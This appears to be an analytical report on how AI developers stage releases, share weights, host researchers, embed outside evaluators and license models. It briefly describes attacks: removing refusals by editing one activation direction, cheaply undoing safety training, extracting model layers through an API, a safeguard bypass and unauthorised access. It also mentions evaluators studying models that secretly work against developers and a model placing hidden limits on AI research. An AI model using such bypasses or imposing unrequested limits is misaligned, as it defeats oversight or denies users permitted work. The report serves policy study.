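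When a developer stages a release by audience, selected partners get the model first. They can look for problems privately, but they are unlikely to use the model as criminals would, and they depend on the developer's goodwill. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, warned that outside auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It suggested letting a neutral body choose who gets access.

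Developers often combine staging by size with staging by audience. OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 to the public, and gave its partners the full model months before everyone else.

### When can staging help?

Releasing a model in stages reduces risk if each stage yields evidence about the next, the developer can stop the next stage when that evidence points to harm, and nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

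Releasing GPT-2 in stages yielded evidence. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, describes the time between releases as a chance to analyse the risks and benefits of increasingly large models. OpenAI's partners used that time well, and some of their questions, such as how readers respond to machine-written news, would have been hard to answer from inside the company.

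It is less clear whether the evidence could have stopped the release. In August OpenAI said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but it didn't say in its announcements how credible or hard to detect the text would have to be. By November the evidence was mixed. Extremists could fine-tune the model for propaganda and detectors weren't good enough, but the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and nobody seemed to be misusing the earlier versions. OpenAI could have used these findings to defend either releasing the full model or withholding it. The outcome would have been easier to trust if OpenAI had written down in advance what would make it stop.

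The remaining condition no longer held once the students published their copy in August. After that, withholding the original could affect only people who didn't know about the copy or preferred the original.

### Nine months then, three months now

The importance of a rival's release can be put as a simple rule:

time protected = the shorter of the staging period and the time until someone else publishes an equal model

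OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over 264 days, but a copy from Brown University appeared after about six months. Withholding the full model for a little over two months after that therefore gave very little protection.

The same timetable would be much less effective today. Raschka's comparison of 3 December 2026 put the best open-weight model about 93 days behind the leading closed ones. If a developer took 264 days to release a leading model in stages, an equal open-weight model would be available for about the last 171. Even with a seven-month lag, the long end of AISI's estimate for hacking, one would be available for about the last 50 days. GPT-2's stages were roughly three months apart, so a single interval would now use up nearly the whole 93-day lead.

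These figures apply to a developer whose model is the most capable available. Developers that publish weights usually have closer rivals. After OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without safety tests comparable to OpenAI's, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Moonshot left only about 12 days between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. If equally capable open-weight models are already public, staging a release does little to prevent misuse, though it can still reveal faults specific to the new model.

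A shorter lead also leaves less time for research. Solaiman found no standard length for a staged release but estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer with a three-month lead can still run security tests and let software companies fix urgent flaws, but it can't wait for a long study of how a model affects elections or hiring. Özcan and colleagues also put the catch-up time at only a few months, but they still want developers to widen access in tiers as they demonstrate safety. Developers can't do that on a fixed calendar, but they can if testing starts before the public announcement and stages take weeks.

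### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried staging by audience on a far more dangerous model in 2026. On 7 April it offered Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to a small group of partners under Project Glasswing. Anthropic thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026), and it expected similar abilities to spread before long. In 2019, GPT-2's partners had studied the model to help OpenAI decide whether to release it, whereas Glasswing's partners mainly used theirs to repair their own software before other people had a similar model.

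MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The initial group had about 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people.

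Anthropic published early results in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 22 May. Most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Fixing flaws in open-source software was much slower. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects and had found, by the model's estimate, 6,202 serious flaws. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Meanwhile, companies using Opus 4.7, a less capable model, had fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely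 because they were repairing their own code.

Restricting access probably reduced risk for companies such as Mozilla, which could fix flaws as fast as the model found them. It gave less protection to software that volunteers maintain. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but the release of GLM-5.3 in August ended the head start sooner.

Selecting the partners may also have failed to keep others out. An unauthorised group gained access to the restricted model within days of its launch, according to a headline carried by VKTR. If so, Anthropic could still cut off that access because it held the weights.

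### From restricted access to public release, and back

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had said that broader access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. On 2 June it said that it had not yet built them and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

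Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing's partners, had the same underlying model but different safeguards. Anthropic explained at the launch that Fable 5 passed sensitive requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 had some of the restrictions lifted. This staged the release by both depth and audience, since everyone got the model's general abilities and selected defenders also got the dangerous ones. It is hard to tell from Anthropic's two announcements what had changed in the week between them.

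The public stage lasted three days, until the US export control order of 12 June. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details, but that Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a bypass method. The government later lifted the controls.

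This is the clearest case of new information stopping, and even reversing, a staged release. But the government made the decision and didn't share its evidence in the order, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would have caught the problem through its own conditions for widening access.

### Were academic researchers included?

GPT-2's four named partners were all academic institutions, but none of the Glasswing launch partners named in the press was a university. Academics still contributed to the assessment of Mythos Preview through two tests of hacking ability, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic supported the development of both tests and reported that the model did best on each. It also offered to support similar work through a programme for outside researchers. AISI, a government body, tested the model and found that it was the first to complete both of its simulated attacks.

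More researchers became eligible later. In June Anthropic planned to extend access gradually to verified academic and corporate researchers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The Decoder reported that selected biologists would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with those against hacking. By September vetted researchers could seek such access through an invitation-only life sciences programme (IntuitionLabs, 2026). Anthropic now offers its latest model of this class to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biology (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

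These programmes mainly let researchers use the model as a tool. A biologist can design proteins with it, but Anthropic's announcements offered no access to its internals for people who want to find out why it behaves as it does. Researchers who used the public version had a further problem. Fable 5.1 could pass a biology question to a different model partway through a study, so IntuitionLabs advised them to record each time this happened and to repeat important analyses. AI researchers also objected to hidden limits that Fable 5 placed on work in their own field, and Anthropic changed course, according to *Behold Mythos!*

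### Thinking Machines' plan

Mira Murati, who leads Thinking Machines, was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggested that her company might make similar case-by-case decisions, since publishing Inkling's weights didn't commit it to publishing those of later models. On 31 July, two weeks after Inkling's release, the company proposed making such decisions in steps, with the developer choosing at each step the most open form of access that the evidence supported.

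| Form of access | Who gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| API | Selected defenders | Find and fix weaknesses before the public has the model |
| Fine-tuning on the company's computers | Vetted defenders | Build specialised tools that detect or block attacks |
| White-box access | Vetted safety researchers | Study how safeguards fail and what the model could do at worst |
| Monitored API | The public | Learn how people misuse the model while the company can still intervene |
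| Published weights | Anyone | Let people own, study and adapt the model |

Unlike Glasswing, the plan gives safety researchers their own stage, with access to the model's internals. The company justifies this by pointing to earlier work on open weights. Researchers found that they could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its activations, and that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

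The stages don't have to follow a fixed order or end with published weights. That flexibility is sensible, but the company hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would stop the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. It acknowledged these gaps and promised a more detailed framework. Without one, two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether to continue, as they could under GPT-2's plan.

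The company also hasn't tried the full sequence on a model that needs it. Inkling was no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, so a longer sequence would have added little protection. For a frontier model, the main difficulty would be time. Fitting four stages before publication into a 93-day lead would leave about 23 days for each. That is enough for a security team to look for urgent flaws, and perhaps for a worst-case fine-tuning test, but short for researchers who first have to learn how an unfamiliar model works.

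Running some stages at the same time would help. Vetted safety researchers could start work the day defenders got the API, which would give them most of the 93 days. But the company would then have to trust those researchers with the model's internals before learning anything from the defenders.

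## Can weights be shared with vetted researchers only?

In May 2022 Meta tried to share the weights of a very large model with outside researchers but not with everyone. Its OPT models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and the largest roughly matched GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through OpenAI's API. Under the terms set out in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), anyone could download the models with up to 66 billion weights. People had to apply for OPT-175B, and Meta would consider academics, people working in government or civil society, and industry research laboratories.

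Meta also published its training code and the logbook its staff kept while training the largest model. The logbook recorded problems that research papers usually leave out. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. The team also changed some settings when training became unstable. An outsider could not learn about these changes from the finished weights alone.

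The licence for OPT-175B ruled out commercial use. Zhang and colleagues wanted researchers to measure the model's limitations before companies built products on it. Their own tests supported this caution, since the model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. The team had added no safeguards because its main aim was to replicate GPT-3. Meta AI said in its announcement that the licence was also meant to prevent misuse. It hoped wider access would bring more people into debates about the ethics of such models.

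Sharing also spared each group from having to train its own copy. Meta used 992 specialised processors to train OPT-175B and estimated that this emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about twice that with trial runs and downtime. At 75 tons each, ten laboratories training their own copies would emit 750 tons. But few laboratories could afford to do this, so most applicants would have had no model of this size to study without sharing. The scientific benefit of sharing was therefore probably larger than the environmental one.

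Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reported in late July that more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for the model. Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. Staff checked each form by hand before sending a download link. They approved about eight applicants a day over twelve weeks. At that pace, approving 4,500 would have taken about a year and a half.

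Meta listed eleven kinds of project that applicants had proposed, such as protein design, quantum physics and translation. Only one mentioned bias, and none was clearly a study of OPT-175B's faults, although Meta had justified the restrictions partly as a way to focus research on those faults. The list comes from a company blog post, which may favour more eye-catching projects.

### The LLaMA leak

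Meta used a similar arrangement in February 2023 for LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Approved researchers received copies under a non-commercial licence. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. Torrents let users pass files directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. It asked websites to remove copies and kept accepting applications.

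Hundreds of groups had received OPT-175B without a leak that drew similar attention, perhaps because few people could run it. LLaMA was much easier to use. At 2 bytes per weight, its smallest version takes up 14 gigabytes, compared with 350 for OPT-175B. Within days, hobbyists had compressed it enough to run on a laptop. Stanford researchers soon showed that fine-tuning it to follow instructions cost less than $600.

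In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. In July Meta released Llama 2 more openly, offering the weights to nearly anyone who accepted its licence and allowing most commercial use. The leak may have influenced this decision, but Meta also had business reasons to want other companies to build on its models.

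Nobody has publicly traced a serious attack or comparable harm to the leaked files. This is some evidence that the leak did little damage, though, as with GLM-5.3, misuse could have gone unnoticed. The leaked models were also weak by current standards, and Llama 2 replaced them only about four and a half months later. A leak of Claude Mythos Preview's weights during Project Glasswing would have been far more serious, because it would have given attackers the tool defenders were using to prepare.

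### Why one leak is enough

A system that hands out copies fails if a single recipient lets one escape, whether through malice, theft or a badly configured server. Suppose each of n recipients has the same independent chance p of leaking the weights in a year:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Recipients | If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking | If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|
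| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 668, as with OPT-175B in July 2022 | 48.7% | 96.5% |

The individual chances are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why careful vetting isn't enough to protect a large programme. Vetting lowers the chance of a leak through any one recipient (p), but each approval increases the number of recipients (n). A developer could hide a different mark in each copy to identify the source of a leak. This might deter a researcher from sharing the files on purpose, but it wouldn't stop a thief or recover leaked files.

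Trained refusals don't offer much protection after a leak either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing.

Sharing weights with vetted researchers can work when the group is small or when the model would do little harm if it became public. It is a poor way to give hundreds of universities a model that would be dangerous if misused.

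### Research APIs

The alternative is structured access, in which researchers work with the model while the developer keeps the weights. The simplest version is a research API, an ordinary API with extra functions. It could return the probability of any word the researcher chooses, keep old versions available for repeat experiments, or let the researcher write the opening words of the model's answer. These functions would be enough for much of the research on memorised books and biased hiring, and for the best tools in *AuditBench*, but they wouldn't let researchers look at activations.

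A research API could also switch off the developer's filters, since these can distort measurements. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and found that OPT-175B was considerably better at recognising hate speech. They suspected that safety controls in the API had affected GPT-3's answers, but with only API access they couldn't separate the effect of the controls from that of the model.

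Extra functions also give attackers more ways to exploit a model. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of two small OpenAI models through the API for less than $20, using functions that reported and adjusted word probabilities. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder. Toh and Jain cite another study in which researchers removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning API. A developer can at least detect that kind of attack and withdraw access to the altered model.

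Researchers who use an API normally keep their results and can publish them without the company's approval, unless they have agreed to other terms. But the company may learn from a critic's requests what they are investigating long before the paper appears, and it can close their account.

### Hosted environments

Research on activations, gradients and new fine-tuning methods needs deeper access. The US National Deep Inference Fabric already provides some of this for open-weight models by running researchers' experiments on its own machines. A developer could do the same with a closed model by running researchers' programs on the machines that hold the weights and releasing only the results. Thinking Machines could use this setup for the white-box stage of its release plan.

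Limiting how much data leaves would protect the weights, but it would also restrict the research. Suppose a developer hosted OPT-175B and let each researcher take out 1 gigabyte a day. Someone who wanted to smuggle out all 350 gigabytes of weights would need almost a year. But the model has 96 layers, and each produces 12,288 numbers for every token it processes. At 2 bytes per number:

activations per token = 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.4 megabytes

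A researcher could export the full activations for only about 420 tokens a day, which is less than a page of text. In most studies, researchers could work within this limit by doing the analysis inside the environment and exporting summaries. They would then depend on the developer's machines and software, and on its decisions about what may be exported. The developer would probably see the results first, and other scientists could repeat the work only if the developer gave them access too.

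### Evaluators inside the company

Some questions about safety can't be answered from the model alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model may cause harm while the company's staff are using it, long before release. The danger also depends on procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that outsiders couldn't verify whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

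In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let selected evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, would get "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four participating organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, described their projects in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

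| Evaluator | Scale | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation |
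| METR, at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the quality of its monitoring |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Continuing collaboration | The model's internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

This kind of access allows research that even published weights wouldn't. Depending on the project, OpenAI's assessors can see unreleased checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, and talk to the staff who built the model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions Apollo accepted in return. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

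A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor often fails. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find other evidence, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

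OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. By December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its project. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that this might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

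### METR and the redacted evidence

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, is a good test of how independent this work can be. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

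METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is believable, since an account of how one company accelerates its research could help its competitors do the same. But the same reason applies to much of the evidence needed to check METR's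 conclusion.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. This is much better than an unmarked omission. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR had to use a good deal of it because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

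Anthropic probably didn't dictate the conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed to show much about the risk. In November, alongside the main assessment, METR published a second critical review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

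That review depended on access to private documents. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Someone with only the public report could not have known how close to the threshold the company thought it was. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed.

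METR has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside their companies, and published a report on each. Outside researchers with only the weights could not run such tests, because the monitoring is separate from the model.

The companies have nevertheless kept control of the evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, in May, but each could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, although it made no redactions. Under the terms it announced in October, Anthropic can no longer veto findings and can redact only certain categories of information, but it decides which information falls into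 those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

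METR's critical reviews are a fair answer to the suspicion that friendship stops it from criticising, but they don't resolve the objection about authority. Although Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

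### Who gets in, and who is refused

Every form of restricted access requires someone to choose the researchers. Meta prioritised people with publications and an institutional email address for access to OPT-175B. These criteria are easy to check and help exclude impostors, but they put journalists, small community groups and beginners at a disadvantage. Gokaslan and Cohen, the students who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019, might have waited a long time for approval.

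The programmes of 2026 are much narrower than the one for OPT-175B, which reached about 300 universities in under three months. OpenAI's pilot began with four specialist organisations, whose projects concern dangerous or deceptive behaviour and the monitoring meant to catch it. A sociologist who studies hiring or a lawyer who studies copyright would gain little beyond what the evaluators publish, and couldn't easily repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, now chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said in October that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights, as EconoTimes reported.

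Companies may also choose evaluators with whom they have other business. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. That doesn't make Goodfire's research wrong, and the company reportedly turned the offer down. But a company that helps to improve a model is badly placed to judge it independently. Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes or a standards body, rather than developers, set the conditions of access. A review board could also set them.

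Outsiders can't easily find out whether developers turn critics away. In its July 2022 post, Meta gave the number of approvals but not the number of refusals or the reasons for them, so readers couldn't tell a rejected critic from an applicant still in the queue. METR's experience is encouraging, since Anthropic gave it wider access five months after METR published an unfavourable review. But developers have more reason to admit a well-known evaluator, whose exclusion people would notice, than an unknown doctoral student.

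Technology companies have cut off researchers they found unwelcome before. In 2021 Facebook (now Meta) disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform, saying they had broken its privacy rules by collecting data without permission. The image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its model could produce near-copies of film stills.

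### Legal protection for good-faith research

Researchers who test a model without an invitation may break the developer's terms of use, because looking for failures often means asking for harmful or copyrighted material. The developer could then close their accounts or, in principle, sue them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024 by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes two promises that developers could make. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers from having their accounts suspended. To prevent attackers from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or other trusted organisations approve people in advance, or offer an independent appeal after a suspension. More than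 300 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter in support.

The precedent for this is computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. HackerOne, which runs such reporting programmes, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research in January 2026 that companies can adopt. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so it wouldn't stop a copyright holder from suing, or protect someone who published instructions for a weapon in their results.

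The law has changed less. US copyright law restricts the bypassing of technical locks, and researchers asked for an exemption for testing AI models for bias and other faults. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Office took the concerns seriously but thought that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came mostly from companies' control over their own services rather than from the ban on bypassing locks, so an exemption wouldn't have restored a suspended account.

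## Can a licence control how a released model is used?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up technical control over them but can still attach legal terms. Meta, for example, prohibited commercial use of OPT-175B.

| Kind of terms | Who may use the weights | For what | What passes on to later copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only (LLaMA, Qwen2.5-3B) | Approved researchers, or anyone with a non-commercial purpose | Research, but not commercial products | Usually the same limit, if the licence allows sharing at all |
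| Behavioural-use (BLOOM) | Anyone, including businesses | Anything except a list of forbidden uses | The list of forbidden uses |
| Custom commercial (Llama 2 and 3.1) | Nearly anyone, but the largest companies need Meta's separate permission | Most purposes, within Meta's use policy | Meta's terms and, for Llama 3.1, rules on naming |
| Permissive (Apache 2.0, MIT) | Anyone | Any purpose | The licence text and copyright notices, but no limits on use |

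*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that even permissive licences require anyone who redistributes a model to keep the licence text, the copyright notice and the attribution.

Meta's terms mix rules against misuse with rules that protect its business. Llama 2's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, a condition that affects only a few of Meta's largest rivals. It also forbids using the model's output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that rule for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and instead required developers to begin the name of any model they built from it with "Llama".

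Researchers who compare several models have to keep track of the terms for each one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used models from four families under four sets of terms. Three of its Qwen models were under Apache 2.0, but the smallest was under a non-commercial research licence. Google's code for Gemma 2 was under Apache 2.0, but the weights were not. The study's release contains code and results but no altered weights, and includes a warning that anyone who shares altered versions must check the terms of the model they started from.

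### BLOOM's licence, from the first user to the customer

The BigScience project wrote a behavioural-use licence for BLOOM, its multilingual model, in May 2022. The licence forbids thirteen uses, including breaking the law, harassing people, publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and giving medical advice or interpreting medical results (BigScience, 2022). According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, BigScience chose uses that it thought the model was technically unsuited for or that raised ethical or legal concerns.

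Suppose a university laboratory downloads BLOOM and passes a copy to a start-up. The start-up fine-tunes it on hospital letters and sells a clinic online access to the fine-tuned model.

The laboratory may run, test and alter BLOOM for any purpose not on the list. When it shares a copy, it has to include the licence, keep the copyright notices and tell the start-up that the listed uses are still forbidden.

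The start-up's altered model counts as a "derivative", so the same restrictions apply to it. They would also apply if the start-up trained a different model on BLOOM's output to imitate BLOOM. The start-up must mark the files it changed and include the restrictions in its contract with the clinic as an enforceable term. It can add other terms, such as a fee, but it can't remove the restrictions. These obligations apply even if the start-up keeps the weights on its own servers, because the licence counts a hosted service as distribution.

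The clinic never receives the weights and may never have heard of BigScience. Its contract with the start-up should let it use the service to sort letters by department but forbid using it to explain a patient's blood test. If the clinic does so anyway, it breaks that contract. If the start-up left the restriction out, it has breached BigScience's licence, but the clinic probably hasn't broken any agreement. The restriction reaches the customer only if everyone in between includes it in their contracts.

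The licence also reserves BigScience's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but BigScience has no technical way to restrict the use of a copy on someone else's computer.

The wording can also affect legitimate research, because testing a model counts as using it and the licence has no general exception for research. Someone who asks BLOOM medical questions to measure its errors probably complies, since the purpose isn't to give advice. The rule that users must disclose when text is machine-generated is more of a problem. In yjernite's thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher who studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text objected that the method can't work if the text is labelled as machine-written, and feared that wide use of this clause would threaten a field that could help people evade censorship.

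### Does copyright protect weights?

A copyright owner can sue people who copy a work without permission, even if they never signed anything. Software licences get much of their force from this. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a copyright owner could enforce the conditions of an open-source licence through a copyright claim.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that US developers can use copyright to enforce a licence on model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and an algorithm sets the billions of numbers in a model. Developers choose the data and the training method, but Henderson and Lemley compare this to instructing a commissioned artist. US copyright also doesn't cover methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a method for turning input into output.

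Developers could argue that copyright covers weights because courts protect compiled software, which people can't read either. But compiled software comes from code that a programmer wrote, and nobody writes weights that way. A developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data, though taking everything on the web involves little creative selection. Or it could argue that the model contains memorised text that the developer owns, which would be awkward for a company defending itself against authors who say the model contains their books.

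The short program that runs a model is easier to protect, but users can replace it with another. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about weights under Canadian and EU law. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) still found no settled precedent on the question.

### Can terms bind someone who never agreed to them?

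Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who make it. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the terms, which US courts usually treat as agreement. But people often upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those may not have agreed to any terms.

A US court applied similar reasoning against Meta in January 2024. Meta had sued the company Bright Data for collecting public information from Facebook and Instagram, which Meta said broke its terms. The court rejected the claim because Bright Data could reach the information without logging in or using an account covered by those terms.

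Even a person who clicked "accept" may have a defence, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 1996 an appeals court held in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* that ordinary contract claims are not equivalent, and many courts still follow that ruling. Others have recently become more willing to dismiss claims based on terms that mainly forbid copying. Henderson and Lemley think that some narrow rules against harmful use could survive, but that rules against building competing models are more vulnerable, partly because of competition law.

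Another difficulty is that a separate use policy may conflict with a permissive licence. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but also has a usage policy that restricts what people do with them. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for further limits because it already grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. They also found that the pages describing Qwen models didn't mention the policy, so many users wouldn't know it existed. A developer can at least get clear agreement from people who download the model directly from it. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swiss team behind Apertus 1.5 does this by combining Apache 2.0 with a gated download that records acceptance of a use policy.

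### Finding a breach and doing something about it

To enforce a licence, a developer first has to learn that someone has broken its terms. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) support behavioural-use licences, but in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* they call the tools for detecting breaches "severely lacking". Software can scan public code and find that a program loads a certain model, but it can't easily detect whether the program's owner is using it to harass people. Hidden marks in the weights or output might help identify the model, and the public could report suspected breaches, but universities and small groups would still struggle to investigate the reports.

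A developer that finds a breach can ask websites to remove the files, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak. Meta sent notices under US copyright law, but eventually gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. These challenges threatened Meta's efforts because the notices depended on Meta owning a copyright in the weights.

A hosting site can also enforce a licence without a court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned singing model of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Hugging Face staff said the model's political use broke a custom licence on one of its components. The site at first redacted the public record of the removal request and restored part of it only after press coverage. The case shows that licence terms can have an effect several steps after the original release, and that a clause can be used to justify removing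 political satire.

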